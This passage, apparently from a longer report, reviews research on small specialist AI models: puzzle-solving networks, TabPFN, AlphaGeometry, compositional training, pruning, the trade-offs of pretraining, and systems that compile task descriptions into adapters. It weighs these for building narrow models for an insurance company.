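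Davis and colleagues combined an 800,000-parameter network with explicit search. The network keeps a list of the digits still possible in each cell, and at each step it crosses off those it classifies as impossible. If that doesn't solve the puzzle, the program picks an unfinished cell, enters the digit the network rates most likely, and continues. A separate output signals when the entries contradict each other, and the program then starts again from the original puzzle. After training on 1,000 Sudokus and their reshuffled copies, the system solved 99.988 percent of the test puzzles within 1,000 rounds of search, and 99.999 percent within 10,000.

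Its failures are also easier to detect. In 1.27 million attempts it gave only four wrong answers, and in every other failure it ran out of time without answering. A company could pass the unanswered cases to a fallback, whereas the Tiny Recursive Model fills in every grid whether or not the answer is right. On Maze-Hard, however, all six of the system's failures in three runs were wrong answers, though it found a shortest path in 99.8 percent of the mazes. Most of the wrong paths reached the goal but were a few steps too long, which is hard to detect without considering the whole maze.

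### Comparison with general models

When first published, the small networks outscored several well-known general models on ARC-AGI-2, but general models are now far ahead. Baek and colleagues list 31.1 percent for Google's Gemini 3 Pro on hidden puzzles, compared with 7.8 percent for the Tiny Recursive Model and 9.5 percent for their own network on public puzzles. In February 2026, Google reported a verified 77.1 percent for the next version, Gemini 3.1 Pro.

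General models are catching up with the small models on Sudoku-Extreme. In April 2026, Davis and colleagues gave 200 of the puzzles to each of three general models, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, and none of them solved any. In October they tried newer models on 50 puzzles from each of two benchmarks. They asked for the solution in text and did not mention any code tool.

| Model | Sudoku-Extreme (percent) | Maze-Hard (percent) | Cost per Sudoku (US dollars) |
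|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 68 | 26 | 1.42 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54 | 26 | 1.02 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 44 | 12 | 0.19 |

The score for GPT-6 Astra is uncertain by more than ten points in either direction because it is based on only 50 puzzles. Many of the failures were unfinished or misformatted answers rather than wrong solutions. Claude Opus 5.5 reached its limit of 100,000 tokens on 14 Sudokus, and 16 to 18 of each model's maze answers had a formatting fault, usually a row with 29 characters instead of 30. The general models might therefore do better with a higher token limit or a more convenient format, but they remain well behind the best small networks on both benchmarks.

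A general model that can run code can solve a Sudoku by writing a backtracking program, which fills in cells one at a time and undoes its last choice when a cell has no legal digit left. *G-RRM* (2026) points out that this method always finds a solution if there is one. In Joshua8 AI's *Sudoku Night*, a blogger's informal test, Claude Code wrote such a program in 15 seconds, and the program ran in less than a tenth of a second. The blogger used only one puzzle, but the guarantee applies to every Sudoku, so a working program should solve the whole benchmark given enough time. For a company that needs Sudokus solved, the program is better than either kind of model.

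General models also have an advantage when the rules change. Davis and colleagues invented a variant, Snowflake Sudoku, in which the cells form hexagons. The three general models tested in October solved 96 to 100 percent of the puzzles with the rules stated in the instructions and no extra training. The small network solved all of them after training on 1,000 examples of the variant. These puzzles are much easier than Sudoku-Extreme. When Davis and colleagues tried their method on ARC-style puzzles, where every puzzle has a new rule, it reached at most about 36 percent, and more search did not help.

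Fine-tuning a small language model on the same data does not combine the strengths of general and narrow models. Davis and colleagues trained a Qwen model with 800 million parameters on 1,000 Sudokus from the benchmark, without reshuffled copies, and asked it to write out the 81 digits directly. It solved nearly all puzzles with one empty cell, 55.9 percent of those with 16 randomly chosen empty cells, and none of the 256 real test puzzles. Their own network, a thousandth of the size and also trained without reshuffled copies, solved 96.5 percent. The comparison suggests that the form of the network and the use of search can matter much more than size. It doesn't show that pretraining is a disadvantage, because the Qwen model could not reason step by step or search.

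### Three cases outside puzzles

TabPFN predicts missing values in one column of a table, such as whether each customer will cancel a policy. In *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model*, Hollmann, Müller and colleagues (2025) trained it on roughly 100 million program-generated tables. For each table, the program draws a random graph of causes and effects, assigns random formulas to the links, and uses the result to generate rows of numbers. It then hides some of the values in one column, and TabPFN learns to predict them from the remaining rows. A company can then supply its own table, including rows with known answers, and TabPFN predicts the missing values in a single pass without changing its weights.

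The tests used real tables with up to 10,000 rows and 500 columns. On a scale where 1 is the best result for each table and 0 the worst, TabPFN averaged 0.939 on classification tasks, while CatBoost, a leading conventional method, averaged 0.752 with standard settings. In 2.8 seconds, TabPFN gave better predictions than a combination of conventional methods that had four hours for tuning. A later version, TabPFN-2.5, appeared in November 2025 and handles tables with up to 50,000 rows and 2,000 columns. Its developer, Prior Labs, reports that it beat the standard settings of XGBoost, another popular method, on every small or medium-sized classification table in its comparison. Generated data alone were therefore enough to train a very good model, but the company also offers a variant with additional training on real tables, which performs better still.

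TabPFN is a narrow model with an unusually broad task. It can predict cancellations, crop yields or machine failures because its training tables were generated to imitate many possible relations between columns, rather than the data of one business. The developers did not have to know in advance which tables users would supply. But someone must still provide correct answers for some of the rows, so the insurance company would need its own labelled records.

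AlphaGeometry, from Google DeepMind, proves theorems in plane geometry. *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations* (Trinh et al., 2024) describes its training data. A program draws random points, lines and circles, and a symbolic engine, which applies fixed rules of geometry, deduces everything that follows from them. The program then traces each conclusion back to the parts of the figure that its proof requires. Sometimes the proof needs a point that the theorem doesn't mention. For instance, adding the midpoint of the third side helps prove that a triangle with two equal sides has two equal angles. Of about 100 million generated theorems, 9 million needed such an addition.

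A language model with 151 million parameters learned from these proofs to suggest such additions. When AlphaGeometry works on a problem, the engine first deduces as much as it can. If that doesn't solve the problem, the language model suggests a new point and the engine tries again. On 30 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, the engine alone solved 14 and the combination solved 25, close to the average of 25.9 for human gold medallists. The best earlier program had solved 10. All the training data were generated, with no human proofs. However, the system accepts only problems in its own formal notation, which covers about three quarters of the Olympiad's geometry problems. In July 2025, general models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached gold-medal scores on the whole Olympiad, working in ordinary language.

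*Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search* (Ruoss et al., 2024) describes the chess network. Chess programs usually examine huge numbers of possible continuations before each move, and Ruoss and colleagues tested whether a network could play well without doing so. They took the positions from 10 million games played by people on the website Lichess and had the chess program Stockfish estimate the chance of winning after each legal move. This produced about 15 billion labelled moves, which at 50 milliseconds each would take a single processor some 24 years. The network has 270 million parameters and plays the move with the highest predicted chance of winning. Its rating was 2895 in fast games against people on Lichess, which is grandmaster level, and 2299 against other programs. The two ratings are not directly comparable.

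A program generated the labels, but the positions came from real games. This made the inputs realistic, since random arrangements of pieces rarely resemble positions from play. The labels also gave the network a weakness. In a nearly won position, many moves have an estimated chance of winning close to 100 percent, and the network may move pieces back and forth instead of finishing the game. Stockfish remains stronger and runs on an ordinary laptop, so the network is mainly valuable as an experiment.

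### What the successful cases share

The systems differ in how much of their data a program produced:

| System | Source of the inputs | Source of the correct outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Tiny Recursive Model, Sudoku | Existing puzzle collections, reshuffled by code | Known solutions, reshuffled in the same way |
| Tiny Recursive Model, mazes | Program | Program |
| Tiny Recursive Model, ARC puzzles | People, with variants made by code | People, with variants made by code |
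| TabPFN | Program | Program |
| AlphaGeometry | Program | Symbolic engine |
| Chess network | Human games | Chess program |

Having correct answers that are reliable and easy to produce matters more than using wholly generated data. Such data are clearly not essential and don't explain the successes by themselves. A solver or a fixed rule provides the answers for Sudokus, mazes, theorems and chess positions, and TabPFN's hidden values are known because its generator made the table. Among these cases, only the ARC puzzles need a person to invent each rule, and the small networks do worst on them relative to general models.

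The inputs also have a compact, standard form. A Sudoku always has 81 cells, and a chess position consists of known pieces on 64 squares, so a program can produce or collect inputs that closely resemble those the network will get later. Real tables vary far more, but TabPFN's random formulas evidently cover enough of their common patterns. In all these tasks, the input and a fixed set of rules contain nearly all the information the network needs. The tasks don't require knowledge of what a burst pipe is or what people usually mean by "the other driver".

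Several of the best results also depend on ordinary software around the network. AlphaGeometry's engine turns the language model's suggestions into proofs, and a bad suggestion only wastes time. Davis and colleagues' program tries other entries after a failed guess. The search for Lyapunov functions divided the work in a similar way, with the network proposing a formula and software checking it.

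Flagging duplicate invoices is probably the insurance company's task best suited to this approach. The supplier, date and amount are already in a table, and the accountants can label a few thousand past invoices, including recurring ones such as the monthly rent. Extracting the accident date from a letter is less suitable because customers' letters follow no standard form.

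## Why some narrow skills need broad training

The small networks that solve Sudokus and mazes learnt only from examples of the target task. In May 2025, Michaud and colleagues described a task that networks never learnt when trained on it alone. Most networks did learn it when they were also trained on four simpler tasks.

### A task that resists direct training

The parity of a set of bits is 1 if the set contains an odd number of ones, and 0 otherwise. In the new task, called compositional multitask sparse parity, the answer is the parity of only some of the input bits. A few control bits at the start indicate which subtask applies, but the network must learn from examples which positions belong to that subtask.

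A small version might have two subtasks and eight task bits. Subtask A uses positions 1, 4 and 6, subtask B uses positions 2, 5 and 8, and the other two positions never matter. Suppose the task bits are 1 0 1 1 0 0 1 1. If only A's control bit is on, the relevant bits are 1, 1 and 0. They contain two ones, so the answer is 0. If only B's is on, the relevant bits are 0, 0 and 1, so the answer is 1. If both are on, the answer is the parity of all six bits, which contain three ones, so it is 1. This is also the parity of the two earlier answers, 0 and 1, so a network that can already do A and B only has to combine two results instead of finding six positions.

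The experiment used 64 task bits and four simple tasks that each depended on four of them, so the combined task depended on 16. Michaud and colleagues trained 40 networks on an equal mix of the four simple tasks and the combined task. Within two billion examples, 27 of them learnt the combined task, most in fewer than 200 million. Another 40 networks were trained on the combined task alone, and none learnt it within two billion examples. These networks saw about five times as many examples of the combined task, since it made up only a fifth of the mix.

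Parity is hard to learn because knowing only some of the positions doesn't improve a network's answers. A network that has found 15 of the 16 positions is still right only half the time, because the last bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Training makes small changes that reduce the error, and here almost no small change does. There are 635,376 ways to choose four positions out of 64, but about 490 trillion ways to choose 16. The difficulty comes from the way networks learn, not from a lack of information in the examples. Each example amounts to an equation with 64 unknowns, and ordinary linear algebra can usually find the positions from fewer than 100 examples.

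### How simple skills become building blocks

Michaud and colleagues suggest that the network computes the four simple parities in its first hidden layer (a layer between input and output) and combines them in the second, so it never has to search for 16 positions at once. Networks with only one hidden layer learnt more slowly, and 19 of 40 succeeded. Giving them as many parameters as the two-layer networks didn't help, and only 16 of 40 succeeded.

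This explanation is probably incomplete. Single-layer networks also benefited from the simple tasks, although they have no second hidden layer to combine the results. 13 of the 40 two-layer networks failed even when their training included the simple tasks.

*Distinct Computations Emerge From Compositional Curricula in In-Context Learning* (2025) describes experiments in which a model was given examples of two subtasks, followed by examples of their combination. When most of the examples were of the subtasks, the model mastered the combination only after the subtasks, and its inner layers contained the subtasks' intermediate results. When most were of the combination, the model could learn the combination first. These results suggest that networks can use simpler skills as building blocks but don't always need them.

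*Learning Compositional Functions with Transformers from Easy-to-Hard Data* (Wang, Nichani and colleagues, 2025) adds a mathematical proof for a related task, following chains of look-ups that alternate between tables in the input and hidden tables that the network must learn. A network needs only four layers to represent a chain of eight steps. But if all the training examples have the full length, the number of examples or the computing time needed to learn the task grows exponentially with that length. This holds for a broad class of learning methods used as a model of ordinary network training. Adding chains of one, two, four steps and so on reduces the growth to a fixed power of the length. The proof covers both training from easy to hard and training on all lengths at once, so the examples don't have to come in any particular order.

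Michaud and colleagues caution that their parity task is "fairly contrived" and that effects on real tasks may be much weaker. Most useful tasks do reward partial knowledge. A Sudoku network gets a correction for each of the 81 cells, and a network that finds the accident date but not the sum claimed still gets one field right.

A narrow skill can also need broader training when feedback is rare. In *Self-Guided Plan Extraction for Instruction-Following Tasks with Goal-Conditional Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an agent in a game had to learn a series of skills, from collecting wood to collecting iron. It mastered 14 subtasks with structured practice that built up the basic skills first. Without that practice, it mastered five, even though it had flawless plans to follow.

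### Adding the prerequisites to the generator

If a network lacks prerequisite skills, the generator can produce examples of those too. The successful parity mix included such examples. Its "broad" training consisted of five closely related tasks on the same strings of bits, with no general knowledge. The trained network had four extra skills, but each was part of the skill the researchers wanted, so the network was hardly less narrow.

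The insurance company could do the same for a specialist that reads a letter and calculates the payout, which is the repair cost minus the part the customer must pay. The script could also generate letters in which the model has to find only the repair cost, letters in which it has to find only the customer's share, and plain subtraction problems. None of these would give the model a worrying capability.

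Training a model on component skills can even be more efficient than training it on the combined task. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) compared the two as preparation for reinforcement learning on a combined reasoning task. With equal numbers of examples, practising the component skills separately worked better, regardless of dataset size. The model then needed less than a tenth of the combined-task examples to learn to combine the skills.

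Training needs to include some examples that combine the parts of a task. In *Diagnosing Compositional Generalization in Sequential Robot Tasks* (2026), robot controllers had learnt every part of their instructions but had seen only a few combinations. They succeeded on 0.4 percent of new combinations. Fine-tuning on one demonstration of each task in the full set raised this to 54.7 percent, far more than training from scratch achieved with the same total amount of data. The controllers could already make the movements and mainly needed to learn which instructions required them.

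A more serious problem is finding out what the prerequisites are. Michaud and colleagues knew them because they had designed the task. With real tasks, a programmer's guess may be wrong, since networks don't necessarily learn in the same order as people. A child learning addition starts with the units and can add them without knowing the thousands. But in *Shattered Compositionality* (2026), networks failed to learn any of the lower digits when the researchers replaced the thousands digit in the training answers with a random one. The paper also reports that skills learnt in parallel can interfere with each other, which leaves a network accurate on familiar inputs but unreliable on others. Training a network on every skill that might be useful is therefore not a safe solution either.

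Some narrow tasks depend on skills that nobody can list in full, and general pretraining supplies them. To summarize a phone call to a company, for example, a model has to follow who is speaking, recognise a complaint and judge what matters to the company. A huge collection of ordinary text contains examples of all this, but it also contains much that the company doesn't want in its model, so a specialist pretrained on that text isn't narrow in any strong sense.

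Developers may be able to get some of the benefit of broad training without the unwanted knowledge. *Universal pre-training by iterated random computation* (2025) pretrained networks on the outputs of randomly generated computations, which have patterns but contain no facts about the world. When the researchers then trained one of these networks on Wikipedia text or Linux data, it learnt faster than a network with random starting weights. The comparison didn't count the earlier training on about 20 million synthetic examples, and a network that learns faster may still be far from able to write good summaries. Still, this is one of the more promising directions for capability control, because developers would know where all the training data came from.

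### Cutting a skill out of a general model

Developers could instead train broadly and then delete everything except the skill they want, but this is harder when skills share neurons. In networks that had learnt two unrelated groups of parity tasks, Michaud and colleagues found neurons that mattered for most tasks in both groups. According to the superposition hypothesis, this happens because a network represents more features than it has neurons, so each feature is a pattern across many neurons and each neuron takes part in many features.

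Pruning can still be a good way to make a small model, and on Python files it gave better results than distillation or training from scratch. Michaud and colleagues pruned their Llama model by deleting between half and 95 percent of the neurons in certain layers and at least half of the channels that carry information between layers. The distilled models learnt from a larger Llama model with 8 billion parameters.

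The comparison is weaker evidence against distillation than it seems. Only the pruned models started with pretrained weights, so the experiment mostly shows that such weights are a valuable starting point. Michaud and colleagues cite earlier work in which pretraining the student before distillation improved the results substantially. They didn't adjust the training settings for each model size, so probably none of the models reached its best performance.

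The success of random pruning fits this interpretation. In one test, Michaud and colleagues deleted half of a model's neurons and a fifth of its channels, choosing either the parts that seemed least important or parts at random. After 5,365 steps of retraining, the model pruned by importance matched the original's prediction error of about 1.3, and the randomly pruned model's error was 1.301.

Some part of the model may still specialise in Python. To save computing time, Michaud and colleagues estimated the importance of each part instead of measuring it. The estimates correlated well with the actual effect of deletion for neurons (0.80), but hardly at all for channels (0.05). Their "targeted" choice of channels was therefore close to random, and a better method might find more structure.

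Michaud and colleagues tested these models only on Python, so a pruned model might retain a good deal of chemistry knowledge, which matters for capability control.

### Does general pretraining help at equal cost?

Pretraining helps a great deal when text from the target domain is scarce. In *Projected Language Models*, Grangier, Katharopoulos and colleagues trained models with 126 million parameters on nine kinds of text, including court documents and medical abstracts. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens a model is choosing among, so lower is better.

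| Domain text available | Perplexity, trained from scratch | Perplexity, pretrained and fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million tokens | 227.1 | 18.2 |
| 8 million tokens | 45.6 | 14.8 |
| 64 million tokens | 17.6 | 12.0 |

Training from scratch on 64 million tokens did slightly better than pretraining followed by fine-tuning on 1 million. A script can easily write 64 million tokens, but if they all follow a few templates, they are much less useful than the same amount of real text. The comparison also favours the pretrained models, which had up to 530 hours of pretraining on a graphics processor, while fine-tuning on the largest domain sets took at most half an hour.

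A larger experiment suggests that task data can replace much of pretraining. *Post-training is (Massive) Supervised Learning* (Hassid, Adi and Schwartz, 2026) describes models that used the Qwen-2.5 design but started from random weights and were trained only on about 3.2 million mathematics problems with answers, or on about 2.6 million programming problems. A model with 7 billion parameters scored 43 percent on a 2024 American mathematics competition, and one with 14 billion scored 51 percent on a set of competitive programming problems. Models that also had Qwen's pretraining on 18 trillion tokens did better, by 8 to 20 percent. Pretraining with less than 0.1 percent of the original computing power closed up to 84 percent of that gap. The company could reasonably try a small amount of general pretraining before assuming that it needs the full amount.

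Neither experiment gives both sides the same total computing budget. Kotha and Liang (2026), in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, fixed the budget at 4 billion tokens, of which 4 million were distinct tokens from the target domain. They found that mixing general text into the fine-tuning data improved performance on the target domain itself. The gain was equivalent to having 1.87 times as much domain text for instruction following, 1.49 times for mathematics, and only 1.09 times for code.

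DatologyAI's *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) tested mixing domain text into pretraining from the start, as 1 to 5 percent of the total, before the usual fine-tuning on that text. For sheet music in text form, this method matched ordinary pretraining and fine-tuning with 1.75 times fewer pretraining tokens. For mathematical proofs, a model with 1 billion parameters beat one with 3 billion that had seen only general text before fine-tuning. At least 95 percent of the pretraining text for these specialised models was still general.

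Both experiments are about scarce data. Kotha and Liang's model would have had to train on the same 4 million tokens a thousand times to spend its whole training budget on domain text. A generator that can write 4 billion varied tokens removes the need for that repetition, and general text may then no longer be worth including.

Some results do favour narrower data when there is plenty to choose from. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) selected web documents that resembled the test tasks, and matched the results of a good general-purpose selection while using 55 percent as much computing power. Selecting for a single task worked very well for that task but often made the model worse at others, which wouldn't matter to a company building a specialist model. *EvoLM* (2025) found that the benefits of general pretraining levelled off at about 80 to 160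 tokens per parameter, and that going further sometimes reduced performance on specialised tasks.

Outside language, the advantage of pretraining is less reliable:

- For signals from muscles, *EMG-FM-Bench* (2026) compared pretrained models with the same designs trained from scratch. The pretrained ones were more accurate in 106 of 171 comparisons. One family gained about 16 percentage points, while several other designs did worse with pretraining.
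- For time series, *Random Initialization as a Baseline for Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) found an average gain of 2.58 points over the same networks with random starting weights, with 127 wins, 3 ties and 53 losses.
- For brain scans, *Learning Sparse Latent Predictive Foundation Model for Multimodal Neuroimaging* (2026) found that existing pretrained models did not consistently beat a simple network trained from scratch, though the researchers' own pretrained model did.
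- For earthquake recordings, *Are Seismic Foundation Models More Than Glorified Feature Extractors?* (2026) found that pretraining beat a purpose-built classifier with about 100 labelled examples, but not with the full dataset.

In all four cases, the pretrained models had extra training that the comparisons did not count. If a network trained from scratch does equally well, it would do better than the pretrained one given the same total amount of training. But a company that downloads a pretrained model doesn't pay for its pretraining, and one that pretrains its own can share a single run among twenty specialists. *Optimal Splitting of Language Models from Mixtures to Specialized Domains* (2026) derives a formula for when such a shared run should split into separate ones.

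The case for pretraining is therefore strongest for the insurance company's phone calls and claim letters, where the company has few labelled examples and the language varies a lot. It is much weaker for duplicate invoices, which come in a standard form.

### Many skills or one algorithm?

Michaud and colleagues end by asking why a general model is good at many things, a question their experiments can't settle. It may have learnt many separate circuits, each suited to particular tasks, in which case developers should in principle be able to transfer the few they need into a small model. Or it may have learnt a single general algorithm that it applies to everything, and then a specialist as strong as the general model might need most of that algorithm too.

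Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) had earlier proposed a version of the first view in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*. They suggested that networks learn knowledge and skills in discrete chunks, starting with those they use most often, so each skill can appear suddenly while the average error falls smoothly. Their evidence came mainly from artificial tasks with independent skills. The later parity task was meant to include skills that depend on each other.

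Separate skills can share neurons, so overlap between neurons doesn't settle whether a narrow skill needs broad training. Hassid and colleagues' models learnt competition mathematics without first learning about the rest of the world, which lends some support to the idea that skills are separate. But millions of worked problems may also teach a fairly general method of reasoning. If summarizing a phone call depends on such a method, a small specialist model could do well on routine calls and still fail on unusual ones that a general model would handle.

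## Specialists made by adapting a small pretrained model

For tasks that need broad knowledge of ordinary language, such as reading claim letters, a company can download a small pretrained model and adapt it to each task. In 2026, researchers at Waterloo, Cornell and Harvard largely automated this adaptation. A user describes a task in a few sentences and receives an adapter for it, in seconds with one method or about a minute with a more accurate one. The adapted model has 0.6 billion parameters and runs on a laptop.

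### How an adapter works

Each layer of a language model multiplies its input by large tables of weights. If W is one of these tables, a LoRA adapter replaces it with W + BA, where A and B are the two thin tables that training adjusts. A turns the layer's input into a short list of r numbers, where r is the adapter's rank, and B turns those numbers into changes to the layer's output.

Suppose a layer takes three numbers and returns two, and its adapter has rank 1. A is the row (1, 0, −1) and B is the column (0.5, 0). For the input (5, 2, 3), A gives 5 − 3 = 2. B then adds 0.5 × 2 = 1 to the first output and nothing to the second. This adapter can change only the first output, and only in proportion to the first input minus the third. A higher rank allows more kinds of correction.

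An adapter of rank r has r × (inputs + outputs) weights, so its size is proportional to its rank. For a table with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, a rank-64 adapter has 524,288 weights, which is eight times as many as a rank-8 adapter and 3.1 percent as many as the table.

### From a description to an adapter

Developers usually train an adapter on examples of its task. In *Program-as-Weights*, Zhang, Hotsko and colleagues (2026) trained a model that produces an adapter directly from a description of the task. They call this model a compiler, after the software that translates a programmer's code into code a computer can run. The tasks are easy to describe but hard to reduce to rules, such as "Classify if this email requires immediate attention."

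The system handles a new description in three steps:

1. An off-the-shelf Qwen model with 4 billion parameters rewrites the description more clearly and adds a few invented examples.
2. The compiler, another Qwen model of the same size, reads both versions and produces an adapter of rank 64. The adapter has about 38.5 million weights, but the compiler doesn't choose each of them separately. It has 64 ready-made versions of A and B for each type of table, and only decides in what proportions to mix them.
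3. A Qwen model with 0.6 billion parameters, whose own weights never change, loads the adapter. For each email, it receives the rewritten description followed by the email, and writes the answer.

The first two steps take about two seconds on a server, and the user needs them only once per task. After that, the small model runs offline, at about 30 tokens per second on a MacBook.

All tasks share the same small model, so the insurance company would need only one copy. The compressed model takes up about 430 megabytes, and each adapter takes up 23. Twenty tasks would need about 890 megabytes, compared with about 8,600 for twenty separate copies of the model.

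To train the compiler, Zhang and colleagues built FuzzyBench, a collection of 10 million examples in more than 800 categories. GPT-5.2 wrote the task descriptions, then about eight inputs with correct outputs for each. During training, the compiler produced an adapter for a description, the small model used it on an input, and the error in the small model's answer determined how to adjust the compiler. Zhang and colleagues kept a tenth of the descriptions out of training for the final test.

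### How well the adapters work

The main score is exact match, the percentage of answers identical to the reference answer. The table compares the adapted small model with larger Qwen models that received only a written instruction.

| Test | 0.6 billion parameters, adapted | 4 billion, prompted | 32 billion, prompted |
|---|---|---|---|
| FuzzyBench | 73.78 | 49.63 | 68.70 |
| Descriptions written by users | 50.68 | 46.60 | 51.85 |
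| Spam in YouTube comments | 90.40 | 90.80 | 93.60 |
| Spam in text messages | 80.77 | 92.54 | 89.04 |
| Yelp reviews | 95.82 | 97.53 | 98.11 |
| Film reviews | 90.64 | 93.76 | 94.64 |

All figures are percentages. The text-message row uses F1, a score that penalises both missed cases and false alarms.

On FuzzyBench, the adapted model outscored a model more than fifty times its size. Without an adapter, the same small model scored 9.84 percent, so the adapter accounted for nearly all of its performance. But the compiler had trained on millions of examples from the same generator and could learn GPT-5.2's usual list formats and label wording. This helps under exact-match scoring, which counts an answer as wrong if it has the right content in a different format.

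The advantage disappeared on 1,618 descriptions that users had submitted through a public demonstration. The two models scored about one point apart, which is too small a difference to mean much with a sample of this size. Even this test was partly artificial, because GPT-5.4 wrote the one input and reference answer for each description. When Zhang and colleagues checked 100 of the adapted model's answers by hand, they judged 65 correct, compared with 48 exact matches. They don't report the same check for the larger models, whose scores might also rise.

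On the four older datasets, the adapted model did worse than even the prompted model with 4 billion parameters. These datasets cover common tasks that general models already do well. To sort customer reviews, the company could prompt a model of that size instead of training an adapter.

GPT-5.2 scored 96.09 percent on FuzzyBench, but it had written the reference answers, and the test included only examples on which GPT-5-mini agreed with it, so neither model's score is a fair measure of accuracy. The OpenAI model gpt-oss-20B, which anyone can download, scored 85.45 percent, almost 12 points more than the adapted model. It is also smaller than the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. It might share some of GPT-5.2's tendencies, since both come from OpenAI, but a company with a suitable computer could run it locally and would need no compiler.

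The results support making a separate adapter for each task. Zhang and colleagues used the same data to fine-tune all the weights of the 0.6-billion-parameter model for every task at once, and it scored 58.40 percent. A single rank-64 adapter shared by all tasks scored 52.10 percent. The compiler's adapters scored at least 15 points higher than both, although part of this gain may come from the larger models that read each description beforehand.

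Ordinary code is better for some of these tasks. Zhang and colleagues had a language model write Python programs for 100 FuzzyBench descriptions and tested each program on four examples. Thirty programs got all four right. The adapted model scored 80.8 percent on the examples for those 30 tasks, so replacing the working code with a network would have introduced errors. On the 33 tasks where the Python program failed every example, the adapted model scored 63.6 percent.

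### Limits of the tests

Zhang and colleagues tested whether the system tolerates noise in the task descriptions by adding typing errors, bad grammar, ambiguity and careless formatting. They left the inputs unchanged. With heavy noise of all kinds, the score of an earlier version of the system fell from 66.9 to 63.3 percent. The rewriting step explains part of this tolerance. When a variant skipped it and passed the original description to the small model, the score with heavy typing errors was 4.5 points lower. This tolerance is useful for an employee who writes descriptions in a hurry, but the test doesn't show that the model can read a badly scanned claim letter.

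The main results come from a single training run and are reported without margins of error. The tests cover only tasks with one input and one output. Zhang and colleagues looked at a few dozen answers and found that the 0.6-billion-parameter model struggled to build complex structured records and to give the exact position of a phrase in a text. Either weakness could affect a specialist that extracts several fields from a letter. In their log-monitoring application, the model could take in only 2,048 tokens at a time. A ten-minute phone call may contain around 1,500 words, which would nearly reach that limit.

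A person can read the rewritten description, but the adapter is a list of numbers with no readable meaning. Switching to a different small model also requires retraining the compiler. Training it for the 0.6-billion-parameter model took about three days on three graphics processors, so the company would probably rely on someone else to do it.

### Training an adapter in a minute

The compiler uses the same small amount of computation on every task, easy or hard. *Compile by Training* (Deng, Nie and Shieber, 2026) starts with the compiler's adapter and trains it further on examples of the particular task.

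Two teacher models write 2,400 examples from the user's description. GPT-5.4-mini writes two thirds of them and GPT-5.5 writes the rest. A program discards any batch that is incomplete or in the wrong format, but it doesn't check whether the answers are right. Training starts before the teachers have finished, because writing the examples takes most of the time. It runs for 100 steps with 48 examples each, so the adapter sees each example about twice. The whole process took 51 to 99 seconds, depending on the graphics processor.

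Deng and colleagues tested the method on FuzzyBench-Hard, a set of tasks on which the original compiler had produced no exact matches. They had GPT-5.5 judge whether each answer was correct, ignoring unimportant differences in format. By this measure, the original adapters scored 22.4 percent and those trained further scored 83.6 percent.

Such a large gain is unlikely on ordinary tasks. The test set contains only tasks on which the original compiler had done badly, so scores had much more room to rise than to fall. Deng and colleagues do not report a score for a prompted general model on the same tasks, so it is unclear whether 83.6 percent is close to what GPT-5.5 would achieve by doing them itself.

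They also varied the teachers and the amount of data. The quality of the teacher seems to matter more than the number of examples:

| What varied | Different examples | Score (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini alone | 3,600 | 74.6 |
| GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.5, two to one | 3,600 | 85.1 |
| Amount of data | 1,440 | 82.1 |
| Amount of data | 2,400 | 83.6 |
| Amount of data | 3,600 | 83.6 |
| Amount of data | 7,200 | 86.6 |

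Replacing a third of the smaller teacher's examples with ones from GPT-5.5 raised the score by 10.5 points, while using five times as much data raised it by 4.5. The comparison of teachers used 64 examples per training step and the comparison of data amounts used 48, so their scores are not directly comparable. Differences of a point or two may well be due to chance.

### A judge that is also a teacher

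GPT-5.5 both wrote training examples and judged the answers, which could inflate the score. Suppose a company's description specifies "the date" of a claim letter, meaning the date the customer wrote it, but GPT-5.5 interprets it as the date of the accident. Its training examples would then give the accident date, the adapter would learn to extract it, and GPT-5.5 could mark that answer correct because of the same misinterpretation. The judge is also given a reference answer, which should help catch some of these errors. But GPT-5.2 wrote the references, and models from the same developer may misinterpret a description in similar ways.

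GPT-5.5's verdicts matched those of Deng and colleagues in 97.7 percent of 128 cases. The reported error rates imply that GPT-5.5 accepted one of 40 wrong answers and rejected two of 88 right ones. With only 40 wrong answers in the sample, the true rate of false acceptance could be several times higher, but bias on that scale could not explain a rise from 22.4 to 83.6 percent. Bias matters more for the comparison of teachers, because GPT-5.5 was judging the benefit of adding its own examples. That result would be more convincing if another company's model, or people who had not worked on the system, judged the answers.

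Deng and colleagues trained an adapter to turn instructions such as "jump twice, then dance" into commands for an animated character. In a small test that did not depend on a model's judgment, the adapter produced the expected sequence of actions for 43 of 44 instructions written by hand.

### Tasks that take several steps

Some office work involves a series of actions, such as asking a customer for a missing detail, looking up a booking and then changing it. In *Mock Worlds, Real Skills*, Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen models with 8 and 14 billion parameters on 15,096 generated tasks of this kind. They call the method SynthAgent.

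A Qwen model with 235 billion parameters generated each task and its software tools. It then removed important details from the instructions, so that the small model had to ask for them. Another model simulated the customer and the tools' responses, which avoided the expense of connecting to real services. Reinforcement learning rewarded the small model for completing the necessary steps and asking the necessary questions, but gave no reward if it broke a rule of the task.

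On seven established tests of tool use, the two trained models averaged 42.9 and 46.3 percent. A prompted Qwen model with 32 billion parameters averaged 36.0 percent, and the 235-billion-parameter teacher averaged 49.7. Lyu and colleagues found that removing details from the instructions raised the smaller trained model's score on retail customer service from 35.3 to 57.2 percent.

This is encouraging for tasks where the correct output is a series of actions, but the trained models are small general models that are better at using tools, rather than specialists. Their training tasks covered many occupations and tools, plus about 4,000 mathematics and search problems. This breadth makes them less attractive for capability control than a model that can only process claims.

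### Comparisons with current general models

Zhang and colleagues mostly compared their small model with other open models. Other researchers have tested fine-tuned small models against recent general models from OpenAI and Anthropic, with mixed results.

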